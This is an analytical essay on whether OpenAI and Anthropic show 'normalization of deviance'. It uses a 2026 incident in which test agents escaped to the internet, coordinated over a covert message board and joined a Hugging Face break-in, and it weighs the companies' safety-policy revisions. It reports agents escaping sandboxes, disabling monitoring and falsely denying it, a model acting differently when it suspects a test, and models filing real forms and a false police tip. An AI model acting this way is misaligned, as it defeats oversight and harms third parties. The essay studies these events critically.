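An internal team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. The Next Web attributes this knowledge to the company, writing that OpenAI "knew in late May". OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July neither the message board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet responders had found the board on 27 June, ten days before testing resumed.

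OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", WIRED reported. He added that the investigators' theory that day was "wildly different from what we know now". This supports the view that information did not reach the people who needed it, much as what Vaughan called structural secrecy kept NASA's senior reviewers from learning how serious the O-ring damage was. The causes of the incident that OpenAI lists include weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

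This explanation fits the resumed tests of 7 July best. It fits the events of 27 June poorly, because the on-call staff who advised against stopping the test were part of the response that had just uncovered the message board. It also doesn't fit the emails, which had reached top executives, though those emails were about monitoring in general.

OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether the leaders never received the June findings or received them and missed their importance. The June incident file and a record of who opened it before 7 July would help to settle this. So would knowing what the May team wrote down and whom they sent it to.

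*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed employees believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. If the employees are right, staff may now hesitate to pass on bad news. But the dispute became public in October, so it cannot by itself explain what people left unsaid in May or June.

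### How clear were the signs?

Alarms are hard to interpret during a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so an alert about suspicious network activity could mean that the test was working. OpenAI also says that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. A security engineer might have seen a misused service where a specialist in AI behavior would have seen agents cooperating against the rules.

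Anyone judging the decision of 27 June therefore needs to know how many alerts staff had to deal with. Three serious alerts would be much easier to miss among 400 than among five. OpenAI's report doesn't include the total.

Some signs were clearer than others, however. Forbidden internet access clearly breaches a limit, even if its importance is uncertain. An administrator-level intrusion is a serious security incident almost regardless of who caused it. By 7 July the open question was whether the danger had passed, and the staff had blocked only the routes they knew about.

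Uncertainty is also a weak reason to continue when pausing costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that pausing a test for a day costs $200,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 percent chance of preventing the break-in, so the responders did not need to believe that a break-in was likely. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

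Notes from the on-call discussion would show whether anyone estimated the danger and whether anyone considered the downsides of a pause. If the staff had good reason to think the activity was confined to the test, their advice may have been reasonable even though it turned out badly.

### Missing safeguards

According to WIRED, OpenAI had failed to put in place long-established security and isolation measures that might have prevented the incident. Researchers cited in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) called the intrusion noisy, old-school and stoppable. Independent researchers also told The New York Times that they had found flaws that exposed OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. This suggests that the problem extended beyond the tests.

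OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. That is a sensible way to measure them, but it makes containment and monitoring more important. OpenAI says that it had tested the environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. That excuses OpenAI for not having fixed the flaws, but it doesn't explain why there was no other barrier behind them or why the existing monitors were not running.

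Neglect of this kind is not necessarily normalization of deviance. If OpenAI had never monitored such tests, it had not relaxed anything, although the warrant claim could still be strong. The employees' emails are slight evidence of normalization, because executives answered that the tests had to stay on schedule, which resembles the official acceptance of risk in Vaughan's cycle. But to show a drift, someone would have to find earlier acceptances.

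On the public evidence, missing safeguards and poor escalation explain more of what happened than a shift in standards does. The tests ran without monitors that OpenAI already had, and the people who resumed them apparently did not know what their colleagues had found. Ambiguity may excuse part of the June decision. Normalization remains plausible, especially given the release schedule, but nobody has shown what the earlier standard was in practice.

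### Records that could decide

The published investigations describe the agents much better than the people involved. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, with the agents' written reasoning. They identified about 1,200 agents that used the message board, of which some 700 took part in the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reports. That period began after all the human decisions most relevant to normalization of deviance, except perhaps the one to resume testing.

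Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is the largest gap in the evidence for normalization of deviance. Vaughan could reject the explanation that NASA managers broke the rules only because she had the engineers' documents and transcripts of their interviews. Without similar records from OpenAI, readers can see that staff let a test continue but can't tell why they did.

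The documents may still be released. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the incident, according to WIRED. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has also sent a subpoena. Because investigators will read the files knowing about the July incident, they could ask outside security engineers to judge the June file mixed with files from tests that ended harmlessly, without telling them which is which.

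### What a reviewer could have written on 7 July

Before the tests resumed, a reviewer could have asked the May team, the June responders and the July responders what they had seen. Without knowing anything about Hugging Face, the reviewer could then have written that agents had reached the internet against the rules, that they were using a channel nobody had meant to give them, and that an intruder had taken control of the service that carried that channel. The repair had closed the known routes, but nobody had shown that agents that kept trying to get out would not find another.

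That would have been a correct warrant claim, made four days before the break-in. To make an equally good shift claim, the reviewer would have needed records of how staff had handled earlier tests. The reviewer might also have forecast a 50 percent chance that agents would reach the internet again within a month. They did so the next day, but staff noticed nothing until 19 July. An organization can't score warnings about tests it doesn't monitor, so for 11 days the forecast would have seemed to be failing when it had already come true.

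The reviewer is hypothetical, and a real one would not easily have found the right three teams among everyone at OpenAI who had something to report. Someone would have needed a reason to put the teams' observations together. The May team's breach of a fixed limit, recorded in a file that later responders had to consult, could have given them one.

### Rehberger's public diagnosis

Seven months before the incident, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had publicly applied the concept to AI companies in an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The software developer Simon Willison recommended it under the same title (Willison, 2025). Rehberger argued that companies were treating the output of language models as reliable although the models do not consistently follow instructions. He wrote that companies let this output trigger actions with real consequences, and because it usually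 went well, they became less cautious or dropped human oversight. In his words, they confused "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Rehberger and Willison were mainly worried about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model will read. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about this weakness before it caused serious economic harm.

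The essay claims that vendors were becoming less careful and that a run of successes did not justify this. The second claim is sound, just as sixty safe crossings are little evidence that a ferry is safe. Evidence for the first would have to come from particular companies' records, but the passages Willison quotes include no company names or measurements. They also contain no dated forecast, and a warning about a whole industry with no time limit was very likely to fit some later incident.

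Rehberger's argument only partly fits the July incident. He wrote that models would not reliably "stay aligned" and that the danger was greatest when an attacker was involved, but no outsider was directing the agents at OpenAI. The agents were also in a test environment built to contain them, so OpenAI was trusting that environment rather than simply the agents' output. Rehberger's remark about mistaking a lack of successful attacks for security may apply to that trust. To know whether it does, one would have to learn how much of OpenAI's confidence came from its tests of the environment and how much from the fact that no agent was known to have done harm outside it.

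Rehberger's essay therefore resembles the shuttle review of 2000, which described a faulty way of reasoning but found it in other parts of the shuttle. The essay deserves credit for warning early and correctly about an inference, though it did not diagnose OpenAI's tests. The two employees came much closer to doing that, but they wrote to their executives, and the public learned of their emails only after the break-in.

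## Are current responses to AI misbehavior normalization or sound updating?

AI companies have published several years of safety policies, revisions and incident reports, so observers can look beyond a single incident for shifting standards. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues make the fullest case that these companies are drifting toward failure in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026). They compare the Challenger launch with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms behind these disasters. They argue that AI developers show all four.

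AI companies are under pressure to produce. They compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so people who want to delay a release have to justify the delay. Past success also gives developers false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no obvious harm after release, they take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good enough. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate groups. Independent oversight is also weak, because the companies write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

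These conditions could produce normalization, but finding them does not show that it has happened, because a company under heavy pressure might still hold its standards steady. Barkett and colleagues describe oversight of AI as eroding, but they also call its governance "embryonic", and oversight has to exist before it can erode. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often the same mechanisms end in failure.

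More fundamentally, they admit that evidence consistent with normalization doesn't prove it. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, as one would expect under normalization, but one would also expect this of organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

### A test based on policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies with the events around them. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and refine or strengthen the thresholds at which it adds safeguards. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. Its rules should also become more permissive, and it should rely more on provisions that let it adjust to what rivals do.

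They leave this test for future research, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have revision histories long enough for a first attempt. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most revisions, and Anthropic (2026) has published longer explanations online. OpenAI explained its changes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

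| Date and company | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Events around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024, Anthropic | Doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed | Frequent deadlines had come at the expense of thorough testing | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late. It released a new Claude model a week later |
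| 15 April 2025, OpenAI | Stopped evaluating persuasion; added categories for models that copy themselves or hide their abilities; allowed for looser rules if a rival releases a dangerous model | Mixed | To focus on the most important risks and clarify the safeguards | OpenAI released its o3 model the next day |
| 14 May 2025, Anthropic | Stopped requiring protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser | Such theft adds little to the threats in question | Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under this security standard |
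| 24 February 2026, Anthropic | Ended its unconditional promise to halt if safeguards were inadequate; began publishing risk reports and safety goals | Looser on halting, stricter on disclosure | If careful companies pause alone, careless ones will set the pace | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that Claude could automate AI research |
| 8 July 2026, Anthropic | Narrowed its threshold for automated AI research; let fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; required public notice of redactions | Mostly looser | The old threshold could cover steady progress; some information is too sensitive to share widely | Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met |
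| 18 August 2026, OpenAI | Required wider monitoring and stronger isolation; said it would change the framework | Stricter | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities | The stated reasons were the main events |

The table leaves out four smaller Anthropic revisions. The 29 April 2026 revision was plainly stricter, because it let the trust that helps govern Anthropic request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The March 2025 revision was mixed, because it added a threshold for helping state weapons programs but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance.

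Some policy changes have other causes. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The test has no category for documents companies write because of a law.

### Where the coding depends on judgment

In a fast-moving industry, a revision will nearly always fall close to a competitive event. Suppose three leading companies each release a notable model every two months. A date chosen at random has about an 84 percent chance of falling within two weeks of at least one release. New safety findings also appear often, so a researcher could match almost any revision with either a competitive event or a safety finding.

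Counting only the company's own releases makes the test more informative. Three of the first five revisions in the table came eight days or less before one of those releases. With one release every two months, a randomly timed revision would fall in that window only about 13 percent of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but the sample is small and selective, and choosing the window after seeing the dates can make a coincidence look meaningful.

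Before releasing a model, a company tests it and may learn that a rule is unclear or impractical. So even if rule revisions were firmly linked to releases, that would not show whether the company was responding to the test results or to competitive pressure around the launch.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision could support either view. The company missed a deadline and then moved it, which looks like normalization. But Anthropic itself disclosed the delay and other lapses, such as leaving out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It said a three-month cycle had made teams favor frequent tests over better ones. Researchers could check that explanation by comparing test quality before and after the change.

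The revision of May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic's security standard was meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. The policy already made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended it to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that its main concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that they were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak, meaning prompts that get past its safeguards, than through theft. That is plausible, but Anthropic cited no new finding and could have made the same argument months earlier. It widened the exception just as the stricter rule was about to become inconvenient, as NASA did when it set its running limit for cracked pump blades.

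OpenAI's 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* shows how hard it can be to judge whether a change loosens a safety standard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The new version still barred the release of highly capable models until OpenAI had sufficiently reduced their risks.

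Dropping persuasion is more suspicious, because OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A company that stops measuring a rising risk can no longer notice when the risk crosses a limit. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Whether that adequately replaced the measurements depends on how well the monitoring worked.

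### When competition is the stated reason

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is the clearest loosening in the table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The promise was never as firm as it may have sounded, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but ending it was still a real change.

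Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk, and Anthropic needs time to match their precautions. If competitors are close and even one is careless, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also expects to often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

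This revision fits the prediction for normalization almost exactly, because Anthropic made its restraint depend on its rivals. The safety information available at the time supported more caution. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

However, Anthropic did not say that the danger had shrunk. It kept the stricter standard as a published recommendation for the whole industry and explained why it could not commit to following it alone. NASA's booster engineers, by contrast, came to believe that eroded O-rings were acceptable. A ferry company might sail in 40-knot winds because passengers would otherwise board a rival's worse boat, and this might even save lives, but the company would not have learned that such winds are safe.

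Whether Anthropic's change was justified therefore depends on evidence about whether competitors would keep going if Anthropic paused, and whether that would be more dangerous than if Anthropic kept pace. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely. That may justify preparing for it, but it is weak evidence for giving up the promise beforehand. Every company in the race can also make the same argument, and none of them will stop if they all accept it.

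### A threshold that Anthropic narrowed and then met

Anthropic's July 2026 revision looks at first like another case of relaxing a limit to avoid crossing it. The threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, mainly by doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company decided not to count the threshold as crossed if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making that pace dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It explained that the threshold should mark the start of progress that feeds on itself, and that this had proved hard to define.

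In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the narrower threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing in which the company said it had based this decision on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. If Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it, it could have used this uncertainty as a reason to wait.

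Meeting a threshold is useful only if it changes what the company does. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a real restriction, but it applies to releasing models, not training them.

### The case for sound updating

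Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, read the year's incidents more hopefully. They have long argued that AI will change society gradually enough for people to find and fix specific risks. They think the incidents support this view because agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small.

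They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before release. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They still think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is an example of public updating, since they kept their general view but gave up the parts that the incidents contradicted.

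Their central point shows that companies have had a chance to learn, not that they have learned. O-ring erosion also came to light while the harm was small, and NASA studied it for years before Challenger. Finding a problem early is necessary for fixing it early, but it is also the first step in Vaughan's cycle of normalization.

Some misbehavior also took a long time to surface. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not notice until late September. Neither case seems to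 have done much damage, but a more harmful act could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

OpenAI's response to the July break-in is stronger evidence of learning. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models above a certain level of ability use tools. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

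With these measures, OpenAI stopped some of the activity that had exposed other people to risk, which NASA failed to do. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also gave a reason beyond the break-in. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as the company intended.

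Barkett and colleagues argue that in AI companies, as at NASA, people who urge caution have to prove their case. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts instead puts that burden on those who want to continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

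### What the sandbox results justify

A measured change in behavior is better evidence than a run of months without a disaster. Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox, a closed environment, and tests whether its models will use files or passwords from outside it. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. If the newer model behaves the same way in ordinary use, Anthropic has good reason to worry less about this problem.

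However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so it might behave well mainly when it thinks someone is checking. This would explain the whole improvement only if the model was suspicious in about 92 percent of scenarios, committed no violations in those, and committed violations in 39 percent of the rest. If it was suspicious in half the scenarios, its violation rate in the other half could be no higher than 6.2 percent.

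The results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, suggest that suspicion is not the whole explanation. It voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2, yet its violation rate was almost as low, at 3.3 percent. Anthropic could help clarify this by publishing separate violation rates for the scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion and those in which it did not, though that comparison would miss any suspicion the model did not voice.

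The improvement would not justify removing the sandbox. At a rate of 3.1 percent, the model would still commit about 31 violations in a thousand similar tasks, though ordinary tasks may offer fewer temptations than the test. If Anthropic relaxed its containment because of the lower figure, an observer would need to ask whether the company had evidence from conditions in which the model did not suspect a test.

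Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a wider assessment of risk, also cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones have no severe hidden misalignment. On its own, this would be the false assurance from past success that Barkett and colleagues describe. But Anthropic also relies on training experiments and direct assessments of its models, and it lists as a limitation that models might change suddenly as they grow. The argument from experience would become worrying if later reports relied on it more while the other evidence weakened.

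### Whether alarm is declining

AI companies' public conduct in the fall of 2026 suggested growing alarm, whereas the charge of normalization often assumes that their alarm is fading. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He then proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

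That pause allows a rare comparison of OpenAI's responses to similar behavior at different times. OpenAI continued the tests after forbidden internet access in May and stopped them for less than two days after the intrusion in July. In September, it paused for 11 days after limited internet access. The models and circumstances differed, and OpenAI was under far more public scrutiny by September, but these responses suggest that its standard had become stricter.

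A disclosure by OpenAI in October 2026 is harder to interpret. In two recent cases, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them had then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Calling this behavior benign could be the start of normalization, similar to how NASA's engineers found reassuring explanations for O-ring erosion. But OpenAI offered the word only as a possibility, published the cases and admitted that it did not understand the cause. The warning sign would be staff treating a later incident as less urgent because they already considered this kind of behavior benign.

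People can also become more alarmed about a risk while continuing to accept it. Thiokol's engineers grew more worried about the O-rings in 1985, and NASA kept flying. So an observer should look at what companies allow as well as what their leaders say. Amodei still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He presents his view of a pause as one he has held all along, so it is not evidence of a shift.

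The stricter conduct may also be easy to reverse. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after announcing its pause on releases, but still listed the July version as current. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish them. It could end a voluntary pause much less formally, which would leave observers with a poorer record of when and why its standard had changed.

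Outsiders may help to keep that record. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, and plans to include discussions with employees. These discussions could provide an account of how staff reasoned, which OpenAI's report on the July incident lacked. The evaluators' independence is limited because each company chose to let them in.

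US agencies also issued voluntary guidance in October that could serve as a yardstick. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses. A fixed definition would let reviewers compare how companies respond to similar incidents from year to year. But companies have a reason to report less than they know, because a candid report is useful to anyone suing them.

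### What a fair speaker can say now

The table applies the shift claim and the warrant claim to particular practices. For the warrant claim, which is an accusation, "supported" means that the evidence did not justify what the company did.

| Practice | Has the company relaxed its standard? | Warrant claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to halt on its own | Yes, in February 2026 | Unsettled; it depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic paused |
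| Anthropic's protection against insiders | Yes, in May 2025 | Partly supported by the timing and the lack of new evidence |
| OpenAI's allowance for rivals' releases | Yes, in April 2025 | Unsettled, for the same reason as Anthropic's promise |
| OpenAI's tests before the July break-in | Unknown, without records of earlier tests | Supported, because OpenAI did not use monitors it already had |
| OpenAI's response to escaping agents since August | No, it has become stricter | Does not arise |
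| OpenAI's "benign" explanation | Unknown, from a single disclosure | Too early to judge |

None of this supports a forecast that either company will cause a disaster. Barkett and colleagues show how such a disaster could develop, but nobody knows how often companies under the same pressures avoid one. The evidence better supports a narrower forecast that agents escaping from an unmonitored test are more likely to do harm before anyone notices, as happened in the July break-in.

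The evidence therefore supports saying that Anthropic weakened its promise to halt and gave competition as the reason, and that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without adequate monitoring and has since tightened its rules. It does not show that AI companies in general have stopped worrying, nor does the small amount of harm so far prove that they are learning. "Normalization of deviance" is a reasonable hypothesis about some of their decisions, and anyone who uses the term should name the decision and the earlier standard it departed from.

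Researchers could apply the test of Barkett and colleagues to the next revisions without hindsight. OpenAI has said it will change its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Researchers could decide now which events count as competitive and which changes count as loosening, then have two people code the new documents independently. If OpenAI's new framework dropped the rule that staff must pause when they cannot quickly dismiss a serious alert, both coders should record a loosening, however persuasive the explanation. They could then ask what OpenAI had learned since August that made the rule unnecessary.
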